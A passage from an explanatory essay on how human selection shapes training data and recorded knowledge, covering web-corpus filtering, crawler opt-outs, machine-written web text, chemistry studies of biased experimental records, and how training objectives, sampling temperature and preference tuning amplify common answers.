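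The filter can still be useful for removing junk such as repeated boilerplate, which was its purpose, and school newspapers are a narrow test of it. But it favored text that resembled a few kinds of publication, and that resemblance is at best a rough substitute for quality.

### Newer filters

Developers now often use language models to rate the quality of training data. For FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues used Llama 3 to rate the educational value of several hundred thousand pages on a scale of 0 to 5. They trained a small classifier on the ratings, ran it on the whole corpus and kept pages that scored at least 3. This left 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens.

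In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) report that filters of this kind typically remove about 90% of the data. They combined several classifiers, because different classifiers select different pages, and kept 4.4 trillion tokens of original text. They also had a language model rewrite some of it, for instance by turning low-scoring pages into Wikipedia-style prose.

These filters have better evidence behind them than GPT-3's, because their developers trained models on the filtered text and checked that the models improved. But the tests consist largely of multiple-choice questions, many of them from school and university exams. A page can help with such questions because it is accurate and clear, or just because it resembles a textbook. A mechanic's forum post might correctly describe an unusual repair method that is described nowhere else and still be among the 90% that a filter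 removes, and its removal would hardly change an average test score.

Companies that sell the leading models publish much less about their data, so these open corpora may not represent what those models learn from.

### Refusals, paywalls and copyright

Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a robots.txt file. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, obeys these requests. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 9.5% of the websites in its sample refused CCBot. Some news sites refused every popular AI crawler except one, which they allowed because they had a licensing agreement with the company that ran it.

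The share of sites that opt out of AI training depends heavily on which sites researchers count. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million working sites in five European countries in October 2026 and found shares ranging from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. But of the 131 German sites on a list of the world's 10,000 most popular, 31% had opted out. A small number of refusals can therefore remove a lot of text. Lawenda also cites a 2024 audit that found restrictions on 26.5% of the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text to three training corpora, compared with 3.4% of a random sample of sites.

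Many site owners have not chosen for themselves whether to opt out of having their content copied. European Union law lets developers copy lawfully accessible content unless the rights holder has opted out in a machine-readable form. In August or September 2026, the online shop platform Shoptet began adding such an opt-out to its customers' sites by default. In October, 60% of Czech shops on the platform had it. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%. When another provider offered an opt-out that owners had to turn on, at most 2.1% of its sites used it. One company's default setting thus determines whether thousands of shops are available for training, regardless of the quality of their text.

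Refusals can also lower the quality of the collected data. According to figures that Lawenda cites, 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file refuse at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports that popularity alone does not explain news sites' practices. A developer who respects these refusals will collect a smaller share of the reliable news than of the unreliable news, unless older snapshots or licences fill the gap.

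Most of what Common Crawl lacks is missing for reasons other than a site's refusal to be crawled. Lawenda drew 10,000 names at random from the register of Slovak domains and found that 7,787 led to working sites. Three Common Crawl snapshots from the summer of 2026 had recorded only 26% of those sites. Of the sites they had missed, 2.75% refused Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot. The others may have had few links for a crawler to follow.

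Common Crawl can save only public pages, so sites with paywalls or logins are probably underrepresented, as the Pew Research Center notes. Much of the scientific literature is behind paywalls, and many companies keep their working methods on internal sites that outside crawlers can't reach.

Copyright can exclude far more if a developer uses only text that is free to reuse. Almost all American books published before 1931 are out of copyright, but most later ones are not, so such a corpus will contain old manuals and few recent ones. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. Models they trained on it performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size. A model can therefore gain considerable general ability from free text, but ordinary benchmarks wouldn't reveal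 which methods were missing from its training data.

### Text written by machines

All these steps now also apply to text that no person wrote. Visokay and colleagues ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and estimated that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share has grown by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025.

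Detectors of machine-written text make many mistakes, so Visokay and colleagues measured false alarms on pages from before 2022, when almost no such text was online. They rechecked 20,100 of these pages with a stricter commercial detector, which flagged two. Their main detector, Open Pangram, had flagged 1,593 of the same pages. They also used labelled examples to estimate how much machine-written text the detectors miss. This correction is least certain outside English, where Open Pangram caught only 36% of the examples and more than half of the pages were in languages with no examples.

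In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the same detector and found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues estimated 33% a month later for pages only in English. Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages flagged, without correcting for the detector's errors. Their false-alarm rate on .com pages was about 1% before 2022. If it was still 1% in 2026, both figures could be right only if the detector caught about 28% of the machine-written pages. It caught 72% of fully machine-written English text in one of the tests that Visokay and colleagues used, so missed pages probably don't explain the whole gap. The two studies may also have set the detector's threshold differently, which would change how much a model must edit a page for it to be flagged.

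Estimates for new text are closer together. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) classified about 35% of newly published websites in mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted. But only 10% to 15% of the pages in the Pew samples have a publication date in their code, so the age of most is hard to establish.

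The share also varies by type of site. Visokay and colleagues estimated it at 29.5% for .com addresses and about 6% for .edu and .gov. It was 11.6% on the sites with the most important links from other sites and 27.5% on the least connected ones. A developer can therefore reduce machine-written text by favouring institutions and well-connected sites, but this would also remove many small businesses and hobbyists who write about their own methods. Using only pages from before 2022 would avoid nearly all machine-written text, but it would also exclude everything people have discovered since.

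Developers add some machine-written text to corpora on purpose. In Nemotron-CC, 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens (30%) are rewritten or generated text.

A page's wording and the solution it describes can also come from different sources. A chemist may ask a model to tidy up the description of a new procedure, and that page adds a human discovery to the record. If a website owner asks a model for 50 articles on removing stains, the articles will mostly repeat methods already in the model's training data. A detector could flag both kinds of page, so the share of machine-written pages doesn't show how many of the solutions in a corpus came from people.

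## Chemistry: human-chosen data tested against random data

Unlike researchers in most fields, chemists can often check whether the solutions missing from the record would have worked, by running the experiments that earlier chemists avoided. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) did this in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* for crystals called amine-templated metal oxides. An amine is an organic molecule that contains nitrogen. To make these crystals, a chemist seals an amine in a vessel with metal compounds and water, then heats the mixture, hoping that a crystal forms around the amine. Different amines produce different structures, so chemists looking for new materials have good reason to try many.

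### Popular and unpopular amines

To publish a new crystal structure, researchers have to deposit it in a public database. Jia and colleagues found 5,010 structures of this kind there, containing 415 different amines. 70 of the amines (17%) accounted for 79% of the structures. Those 70 appeared in an average of 56 structures each, and the other 345 in about three each.

According to *Confessions of an Irrational Chemist*, the team was building a model to suggest new syntheses when they happened to notice that their training data clustered around a few recipes.

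An ingredient may be popular because it works best. By one measure, protein chemists underuse polyethylene glycol, an additive that helps proteins crystallise. Jia and colleagues cite research showing that it appears in 36% of entries in the main protein database, but that its true success rate is 59% and some proteins crystallise only with it.

For the amines, Jia and colleagues ruled out other explanations. They chose 55 amines that major suppliers sell in 5-gram quantities, of which 27 were popular, 16 were unpopular, and 12 did not appear in the database. Prices did not differ significantly between the groups, and none of the experiments needed unusual equipment.

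Chemists might also prefer certain amines because they lead to more useful materials. Jia and colleagues rejected this explanation without testing it experimentally. They argued that varied uses come from varied structures, so people looking for useful materials should try many amines. This argument is less convincing when a chemist wants to improve one known material.

### 548 random experiments

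The remaining possibility was that popular amines form crystals more easily. Jia and colleagues planned ten experiments for each of the 55 amines and ran 548 in all. They chose the acidity (pH) and the amount of amine at random and kept everything else the same. The students who scored the results did not know which amines were popular. An experiment counted as a success if it produced single crystals larger than about 0.01 mm, roughly the size X-ray analysis requires.

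At least one experiment succeeded for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and for 21 of the 28 others (75%). Chance could easily explain the difference. With so few amines, the popular ones could still have a true advantage of about 12 percentage points, but that could hardly explain why they appear in 18 times as many structures each. A more important limit is that the experiments were all attempts to make one kind of crystal, vanadium borates, while the popularity counts covered many other metals. Some popular amines may work better with those metals.

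Chemists had also been repeating the same conditions. The laboratory's notebooks contained 557 earlier vanadium borate experiments that three students ran over three years. Nearly all used pH 8, the value in an earlier published report. The random experiments succeeded over a wide range of pH, and the amount of amine made little difference. Success was more likely at higher pH, however, and 8 was the highest value tested. The students had therefore picked a good pH for getting crystals, but their results could not show how many other values worked.

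The random pH values were not spread evenly, because they came from a triangular distribution that ran from 1 to 8.49 and peaked at 8. After rounding, about 19% of draws should be pH 8 and about 23% should be pH 4 or below. People chose the limits and peak of this distribution, which the study used as its reference.

### Two training sets

Jia and colleagues next compared models trained on 467 human-chosen experiments with models trained on 370 random ones. Both training sets included failures and covered the same 37 amines, so they differed mainly in the conditions. The models had to predict the results of 110 new experiments, ten with each of 11 amines that were in neither training set.

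For each training set, the researchers tried seven algorithms and reported the best one. Both were nearest-neighbour methods, which predict the result of a new experiment from the most similar experiments in the training data.

| Training data | Accuracy | Successes predicted (of 41) | False alarms (of 69 failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 467 human-chosen experiments | 69% | 19 (46%) | 12 |
| 370 random experiments | 79% | 35 (85%) | 17 |

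Seven of the 11 new amines produced good crystals at least once. The model trained on random data correctly predicted at least one success for all seven, while the model trained on human data did so for only five.

Poor coverage is one likely reason. Since almost all the human-chosen experiments were at pH 8, they contained very little information about the effect of pH. When Jia and colleagues ranked the features of each dataset by how well they predicted success, pH was in the top five for the random data but not in the top 20 for the human data.

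But the test favoured the random data, because the 110 test experiments were also random. Jia and colleagues report that the test experiments lay closer to the random training set than to the human one, and they treat this as a sign that random experiments cover the possibilities better. Two samples drawn the same way would be close anyway, and a nearest-neighbour method depends on that closeness. The random and test experiments also all ran at 90 °C for 24 hours, whereas the older experiments could have used other temperatures and times. If chemists had chosen the test experiments, the human data might have produced better predictions. A random test is appropriate for exploring new conditions, but not for predicting a laboratory's next routine experiment.

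The size of the gap also depends on the choice of algorithm. The best method for the human data used the two nearest neighbours, and the best for the random data used five. When both used two, accuracy was 69% with the human data and 71% with the random data, and each correctly predicted 19 of the 41 successes. Jia and colleagues chose the best methods by their scores on the test experiments, which makes both look better than they would on fresh data. Always predicting failure would have been right 63% of the time, and only three of the 14 combinations of algorithm and training set did better.

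### Where the models disagreed

Jia and colleagues then tested the models' disagreements in the laboratory. They generated 10,000 possible experiments for each of the 11 test amines and looked for cases in which only one model predicted success. They found no such cases for three amines. For each of the other eight, they ran the ten most confident of these predictions from each model that made any, for a total of 100 experiments.

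For two amines, each model predicted successes that the other did not. The model trained on human data got 16 of its 20 predictions right, and the model trained on random data got 12 of 20. For the other six amines, only the random-data model predicted successes that the other did not. Of those 60 predictions, 26 were correct, including at least one for each amine.

The human-data model was therefore more reliable when it predicted success, but it added nothing for most amines. A chemist with time for only a few experiments might prefer it, while one looking for new compounds would learn more from the random-data model. The random-data model's 43% success rate for the six amines was also not far above the 37% rate for test experiments chosen without a model. That comparison is rough because it leaves out the easier cases in which both models predicted success. The study is better evidence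 about chemists' habits than about how much those habits harm a model.

### Recorded failures

The human-chosen training set included failures because of an earlier project at the same institution, Haverford College in Pennsylvania. Researchers there, led by Paul Raccuglia, had gone through about ten years of one laboratory's notebooks. They collected nearly 4,000 experiments, many of them failures, with nearly 300 properties recorded for each, according to Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials* (2016). Most such records never leave the laboratory. Raber, in *Haverford College Researchers Mine Failed Experiments to Predict New Synthetic Materials Reactions*, says five published reactions may come from a hundred attempts.

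Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on these experiments and used it to recommend new ones with amines that were not in its training data. ChemistryViews reports that 89% of the recommended experiments succeeded, compared with 78% of those planned by experienced chemists. The model did as well with unfamiliar kinds of amine as with familiar ones.

This comparison doesn't show how much the failures contributed, because it didn't include a model trained without them. *Guiding materials discovery using reaction informatics*, a conference abstract about crystals of the same general kind, provides more direct evidence. It reports that leaving out failed experiments made models overconfident. A model trained only on successes can get a perfect training score by always predicting success. If only a third of real experiments work, a model that does this will be wrong two-thirds of the time.

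Published data can lack poor results even when every study is published. *What can reaction databases teach us about Buchwald–Hartwig cross-couplings?* examined a popular reaction for attaching nitrogen to carbon rings that has at least 5,000 new examples a year. Yields, the share of starting material that becomes product, were skewed towards high values in both patents and papers. One possible reason is that chemists who get a low yield adjust the reaction until it improves, then report only the improved version.

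Recording failed experiments adds what people tried but did not write up, but the data still leaves out what they never tried. The students' notebooks included their failures and still had almost no experiments below pH 8. Joshua Schrier and Alexander Norquist, who worked on both Haverford projects, write in *Rolling the dice again* that the work on failures led them to ask what other biases their experiments had. They claim that choosing experiments at random is better than relying on people's habits, but not that it is the best way to collect data.

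Random choice is also practical only when successes are fairly common. A batch of ten experiments has a 98% chance of including a success if one in three works, but only a 1% chance if one in a thousand does. Jia and colleagues varied only two quantities, within limits based on existing chemical knowledge. Their approach would be far less efficient if applied to every possible mixture of ingredients.

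### Models that learn what is popular

Much larger datasets are available for the Suzuki–Miyaura coupling, a reaction that joins two carbon-based fragments and is widely used to make drugs. *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends* (Beker, Roszak and colleagues, 2022) uses more than 10,000 published examples. Its models could not usefully predict the best conditions for joining a given pair of fragments, even when the only choices were the solvent and the base.

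A model can look accurate on such data without learning any chemistry. Suppose 60% of papers use the same base, whichever fragments they join. A model that always names that base will match the papers 60% of the time, and information about the fragments won't help it do better. Its score would show how well it predicts chemists' choices, not whether those choices were good. Some of the same chemists later attributed the failure mainly to the lack of a causal connection between the published conditions and the structure of the fragments, and to the absence of negative results from the literature (Angello, Rathore and colleagues, 2022, *Closed-loop optimization of general reaction conditions for heteroaryl Suzuki-Miyaura coupling*).

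Sun and David (2024), in *A critical reflection on attempts to machine-learn materials synthesis insights*, describe the same problem with ceramics and similar solids, which chemists often make by grinding powders together and baking them. Models trained on published recipes predicted the baking temperature to within 100 °C about half the time, and the most useful predictor was the melting point of the starting powders. But chemists already have a rule of thumb that the temperature should be above a third to a half of that melting point. The models may have learned this rule, which does not necessarily give the best temperature. Predicted baking times may partly reflect convenience, since people often leave samples in the oven overnight.

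### The contents of 67,000 recipes

Sun had helped assemble those recipes between 2016 and 2019. He and his colleagues searched 4.2 million papers and eventually extracted 31,782 recipes for making solids by heating powders and 35,675 for making them from solutions.

The recipes cover far fewer materials than you would expect from their number. Sun and David group them by chemical system, which is the set of elements in the product. 7% of the systems account for 80% of the solution recipes, and two systems account for a fifth. The powder recipes are less concentrated: 36% of the systems account for 80% of them.

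They also compared the powder recipes with lists of known compounds that combine two metals with a third element. The collection had recipes for 58% of the known systems with oxygen, 13% of those with sulphur and 6% of those with nitrogen. The nitrogen figure is probably low because chemists did much of the nitrogen work before 2000, and the program used only later papers, since older ones were often available only as scans. Sun and David don't know why sulphur is so poorly covered.

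The collection contains no *metathesis* reactions, in which two compounds exchange parts, so a model trained on it would have no examples of them to learn from. Metathesis is a reliable way to grow crystals of a platinum cobalt oxide, which belongs to a family of materials that can conduct electricity better than gold.

The recipes that are present often lack details. Sun and David's team checked 100 paragraphs that described how to make a solid from powders. In 30 of them, the list of starting materials and products was incomplete, so even an expert could not have reconstructed the reaction from the paragraph. Papers rarely include other details. Chemists told Sun and David that some compounds of oxygen and nitrogen are easier to make in winter than in summer, and that how a person grinds the powder can affect the performance of a battery material. Collins found that physics papers left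 out similar details about the greased thread.

Chemists kept using a slow method to make the best-known superconductor in the collection, yttrium barium copper oxide, after a faster one was available. The collection contains 237 recipes for it and related compounds, and 80% of them use barium carbonate as the source of barium. The average reaction time is 54 hours, and chemists often have to regrind and rebake the material. In 2001 a one-page article in a journal for chemistry teachers reported that barium peroxide could cut a student exercise from 12 hours to four. Sun and other researchers later made the superconductor from barium peroxide in 25 minutes.

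Barium carbonate does make it easier to weigh out the right amount of barium, because the peroxide slowly reacts with air and about 5% of it may turn into carbonate. Sun and David consider this a small drawback given how much faster the peroxide reacts. They say the peroxide is neglected because chemists rely on published recipes, and because most of them make a material to study its properties. A publishable recipe typically takes 10 to 30 attempts, and once the product is pure, people rarely try to make the process more efficient.

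The 2001 article isn't in the collection. With so few examples of barium peroxide to learn from, a model trained on these recipes would be unlikely to recommend it.

### Unusual recipes

Sun and David learned more from the strangest recipes in the collection than from its averages. They reasoned that a recipe with common ingredients and round numbers, such as 12 hours at 900 °C, had probably worked after very few attempts. They took an odd ingredient or a temperature of 835 °C as a sign that the simple version had probably failed.

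They therefore looked for recipes that departed from the usual pattern and read the original papers. One described how to make an oxide of strontium, iron and molybdenum. The usual method was to bake a strontium compound, an iron oxide and a molybdenum oxide together, but the strontium and molybdenum combined first into an unwanted compound, and the product was never pure. The paper's recipe avoided this by baking the strontium and iron compounds first and adding the molybdenum afterwards, which gave a pure product after a two-hour final bake.

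The paper did not explain in terms of energy why this worked, so Sun and his colleagues calculated the energies involved. A reaction that releases more energy generally has a stronger driving force. When all three powders start together, forming the unwanted compound uses 93% of the available energy, which leaves little to drive the last step. Starting with only strontium and iron uses about 25%.

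This led them to a more general hypothesis. Grains of three powders can meet only at a point, so reactions should usually begin between two powders at a time. A chemist should therefore choose a first pair that leaves most of the energy for the final step. Once they knew what to look for, they found about 20 recipes in the collection that fitted it.

Those examples could not confirm the hypothesis, because the team had searched for recipes that matched it. In a fairer test, a robotic laboratory later made 35 known oxides in two ways, once from the three usual powders and once using a combined ingredient chosen using the hypothesis. The combined ingredient often worked better. Some of the best combined ingredients, including three lithium compounds, do not appear in the mined recipes. However, the hypothesis doesn't reliably predict the first reaction in sulphides or in compounds made only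 of metals.

A few unusual records thus led the researchers to solutions that the collection did not contain, although those records would hardly have affected a model fitted to the whole collection. The researchers also needed a database of calculated energies and a mental picture of how grains of powder touch. Sun and David doubted that the machine-learning methods of 2024 could have found the explanation unaided, but they did not test this.

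The case is also a reason to be careful when cleaning data. A program that removes outliers as likely errors would delete the recipe that turned out to be most useful. Keeping every outlier would preserve many real errors, so someone has to check outliers against the original paper, as Sun and his colleagues did.

### Experiments chosen by a program

After failing to learn good conditions from published Suzuki–Miyaura reactions, Angello and colleagues designed a new dataset. They started with about 5,400 commercially available fragments of one type, grouped them by structure, and took a representative from each of 54 groups. They paired these with fragments of a second type and chose 11 pairs that would give very different products. They chose three solvents, two bases, two temperatures and four catalysts, which makes 48 sets of conditions and, across the 11 pairs, 528 possible reactions.

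A robot ran a first batch of reactions. A model then predicted the yields of the rest and estimated how uncertain each prediction was. For the next batch, the program picked conditions that seemed likely to improve on the best so far, and the pairs of fragments with the least certain predictions. The robot ran these, the model learned from the results, and the cycle repeated for five rounds. The resulting data included low yields as well as high ones. When the robot repeated a reaction, the yield changed by only about 2%, whereas repeats by the same human expert can vary by 10% to 15%.

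In simulations, this method found the best conditions with about half as many reactions as random choice. Angello and colleagues then tried the top three sets of conditions on 20 products that were not in the search. The best conditions gave twice the average yield of a widely used standard recipe from 2009.

The most common conditions in the literature made a good default, even though the mined papers had not shown which fragments needed which conditions. All three of the top sets used the most common solvent, base and temperature. One of them also used the most common catalyst, so a chemist who copied the most popular choice each time would have arrived at that exact combination.

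Angello and colleagues chose the options partly by how often papers had used them. Their robot tested combinations of these options that people had neglected, but the search could not have revealed much better conditions outside the usual range.

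## What a model learns from a selected record

A model trained to imitate a record learns how often each method appears in it, even when that frequency has nothing to do with how well the method works. The chemistry models that learned which reaction conditions were popular are a small-scale example of what happens generally in training on text.

### The training objective

At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Averaged over a large corpus, this is the *cross-entropy*

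L = −Σ q(x) log₂ m(x)

where q(x) is the share of x in the corpus and m(x) is the model's probability for it. The loss is lowest when m equals q.

Suppose two methods work equally well, but 80% of the texts about a problem use method A and 20% use method B. A model that gives them probabilities of 80% and 20% has a loss of 0.72 bits. A model that gives each 50%, in line with their merits, has a loss of 1 bit, so training would move it towards 80/20. The q in the selection formula already includes the effects of all five stages, and the loss doesn't distinguish those effects from the quality of the methods.

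The proportions also depend on context, because the model predicts each token from the text before it. This may be why the models that Twist and colleagues tested could recommend one programming language and then write in another. Programming languages appear in different proportions in code files than in articles that compare languages, and a model can learn both sets of proportions.

### Sampling at a lower temperature

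A model's answers can be more uniform than its training data, because of how software picks each token. A setting called *temperature* raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. At 0.5, the software squares the probabilities, so method A's share becomes

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 94%

If 80% of writers use method A and 20% use method B, a model that has learned this split will produce them at a ratio of about 94/6 when sampled at temperature 0.5. At 0.25 the ratio is 99.6/0.4, and near zero the model almost always produces A. Someone who uses the model at low temperature may therefore never see method B, even though one writer in five uses it.

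This calculation assumes that a single token decides the method. Lowering the temperature favours the most common wording, which may not belong to the most common method. If descriptions of A open in eight equally common ways, each opening has a probability of 10%, compared with 20% for B's only opening. At a temperature of 0.5, A's share then falls from 80% to 67%.

Raising the temperature makes the split more even, 67/33 at a temperature of 2, but it also makes mistakes more likely. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research in which higher temperatures were only weakly related to how novel people found the text and more strongly related to incoherence.

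### A chess model that outplayed its sources

Favouring the most common answer is useful when that answer is right. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three small models on games from the chess site Lichess. The first learned only from players rated up to 1000, the second from players up to 1300 and the third from players up to 1500. The models saw the moves as text, without the board or the rules. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish to get a rating, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

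At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models both reached a rating of about 1500, well above that of any player they had learned from. At higher temperatures they lost this advantage. Zhang and colleagues prove that if each source is equally likely to answer every question, a model that reproduces the average of its sources has an expected score equal to the average of theirs, so it can't beat the best of them. A very low temperature instead makes the model choose the move with the most support, as in a vote.

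The gain came mostly from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%. This fits the idea that weak players choose reasonable moves most of the time and lose through occasional blunders, which differ from player to player.

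The third model did not get above 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because players rated up to 1500 make less varied mistakes, and they found that moves in common positions did vary less in that dataset. But the other two models also stopped near 1500, so a network of this size that is never given the board position may have trouble playing better than that, whatever data it is trained on.

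The study shows a model removing people's errors. Zhang and colleagues say it is not evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert couldn't devise.

### Independent and shared errors

Suppose 40% of writers answer a question correctly. In one case, the other 60% make independent mistakes, spread evenly over six wrong answers. In the other, they all give the same wrong answer. The table shows how often a model that has learned these proportions answers correctly.

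| Wrong answers | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over six | 40% | 73% | 100% |
| All the same | 40% | 31% | 0% |

A lower temperature helps when writers' mistakes are independent, because the correct answer is then the most common one, but it removes the correct answer when writers share the same mistake. More data doesn't help in that case either, because the chance that the correct answer is in the majority by luck falls from about 25% with 11 writers to about 2% with 101.

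Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the first case with invented facts. They created simulated writers, each with correct beliefs about some of the facts and random wrong beliefs about the rest, and trained the small model GPT-2 on paragraphs by these writers. When 100 writers each knew only 20% of the facts, the model still got more than 80% right at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as a single writer.

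Several of the selection stages produce shared errors. People have similar limits, so they miss the same solutions, such as those that remove something. Methods drift towards what learners expect as people pass them on. Conformity and path dependence leave thousands of people using a method that only a few compared with the alternatives. When people write, they leave out the same obvious facts and misdescribe the same skills, as the cyclists did when asked how they turn left. A quality filter applies one rule to every page, so it can remove the same kind of method everywhere.

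Typing errors and library fires are less systematic. They can still erase a rare method from the record, but they don't bias the surviving texts toward the same wrong answer.

### Writers who know the subject

Selection can help a model when the people who know better write more about a subject, because a common misconception may then make up only a minority of the text. Suppose nine people in ten hold a misconception, but each of the others writes 20 times as much about the subject. The correct answer then makes up 2/(2 + 0.9), or 69%, of the text on it.

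Abreu and colleagues show that this kind of model, trained on two sources, can outperform both only if the source that is better on a question also tends to write more about it. In their experiment, each simulated writer knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough writers and they wrote mainly about what they knew, and it fell as they wrote more about other subjects.

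Many practical subjects meet this condition only partly. Experienced chemists write most of the papers on making crystals. Their expertise keeps out a lot of nonsense, but it doesn't correct habits they share, such as using a few familiar amines.

### Pretraining or later training

After pretraining, developers usually *fine-tune* a model by training it on examples of instructions with good responses. A bias in the finished model could come from either stage. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of the two stages by swapping the fine-tuning data of two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B.

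The two models are normally trained on different collections of instructions. Itzhak and colleagues trained each model on each collection three times, with a different random seed each time. They then tested for 32 cognitive biases found in people, such as the *anchoring effect*, in which an irrelevant number in a question pulls the answer towards it. For most biases, the score was the difference between a model's answers to a neutral question and to a version designed to trigger the bias.

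Models that shared their pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared their fine-tuning data. On a scale where 1 means tight, well-separated groups and 0 means overlapping groups, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028, and random grouping scored 0.014. The pattern was the same for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned on one of these collections or a third one.

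Pretraining therefore seems to matter more, although a score of 0.104 still means that the groups overlap a lot. The biases were also mostly weak before fine-tuning. *Belief bias* is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one measure of it, OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32 after its usual fine-tuning, while T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. Most of the models kept these opposite directions after the swap. Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency that fine-tuning brings out.

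OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in their pretraining text, so the result can't be attributed to the text alone. The main experiment also used a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources, on a reduced dataset, which may have weakened the effect. And because both models learned from human writing, comparing them can't reveal biases that all such models share.

Resnik argues that later training can hide a bias without removing it. He cites a study in which models described African Americans positively when asked directly but still showed prejudice against text in African American dialect.

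### Raters who prefer familiar text

The swap experiment didn't cover reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers. They tend to choose familiar text, which researchers in 2025 named *typicality bias*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this bias as a cause of models' answers becoming less varied.

A small preference of this kind can work like a low temperature. Developers usually reward the model for answers that raters like and penalise it for moving far from its earlier probabilities m(x). Suppose raters consider two methods equally good, but familiarity adds a·log m(x) to the reward, and the penalty has strength b. The best model under these rules gives each method a probability proportional to

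m(x)^(1 + a/b)

If a equals b, training squares the probabilities and renormalizes them, so an 80/20 split becomes 94/6 at a sampling temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares and renormalizes them again, which makes the split 99.6/0.4.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu which found that fine-tuning on examples preserved variety, while training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers reduced it. After the latter, for 40% to 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark, all the answers to a given question meant the same thing. This may be harmless, since many of these questions are factual and a model should answer them consistently. It would matter more for questions with several good answers.

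*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that models trained to predict human preferences can overvalue length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, partly because of patterns in the rating data.

Developers increasingly use language models as raters too. This could create a feedback loop if training on preferences also strengthened the models' own preference for predictable text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* tested this and found that post-training made models' writing more predictable but barely changed their preferences as judges. This makes the loop somewhat less worrying, but the paper also cites evidence that model judges already favour text they can easily predict.

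One proposed remedy, Verbalized Sampling, prompts a model to list several answers with their probabilities, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Much of its effect may come from asking for a list. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers to simple questions when asked for up to 100 of them, compared with 77.6% using the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. The gap was only about three points with a small Llama model.

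### Similar answers from different models

If models share errors, asking a second model is a weak check on the first. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote identical mottos for a social media page.

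Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reply in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores are hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only about 0.11. But two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. For example, a metaphor that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief may still score above 0.7.

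Schaeffer and colleagues measured the similarity between pairs of answers that responded to the same request but expressed different ideas. The median was between 0.70 and 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. In the original study, 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So part of the effect remains, but it is smaller than the first comparison suggested.

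Counting ideas is easier to interpret. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river. The share was 90.2% in answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 older models. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may just match human writing. The newer models have amplified this preference only if fewer than about 80% of people would also choose a river, and they have amplified it a lot if only 40% would.

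Nobody has measured the human share. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with paid participants, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

Some repetition differs between models. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* notes that Google's Gemma tends to name fictional characters Elara, while others tend to use Elias. Changing the prompt can reduce repetition. Schaeffer and colleagues tested several prompt changes across 12 topics, including asking for a metaphor in the voice of a poet known for startling images. The strongest changes cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. The number of different ideas did not clearly rise, and the researchers didn't check whether the metaphors were any good.

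### How human limits may help learners

A record shaped by human limits may also be easier to learn from, because a learner with similar limits might have a suitable inductive bias for human-written text.

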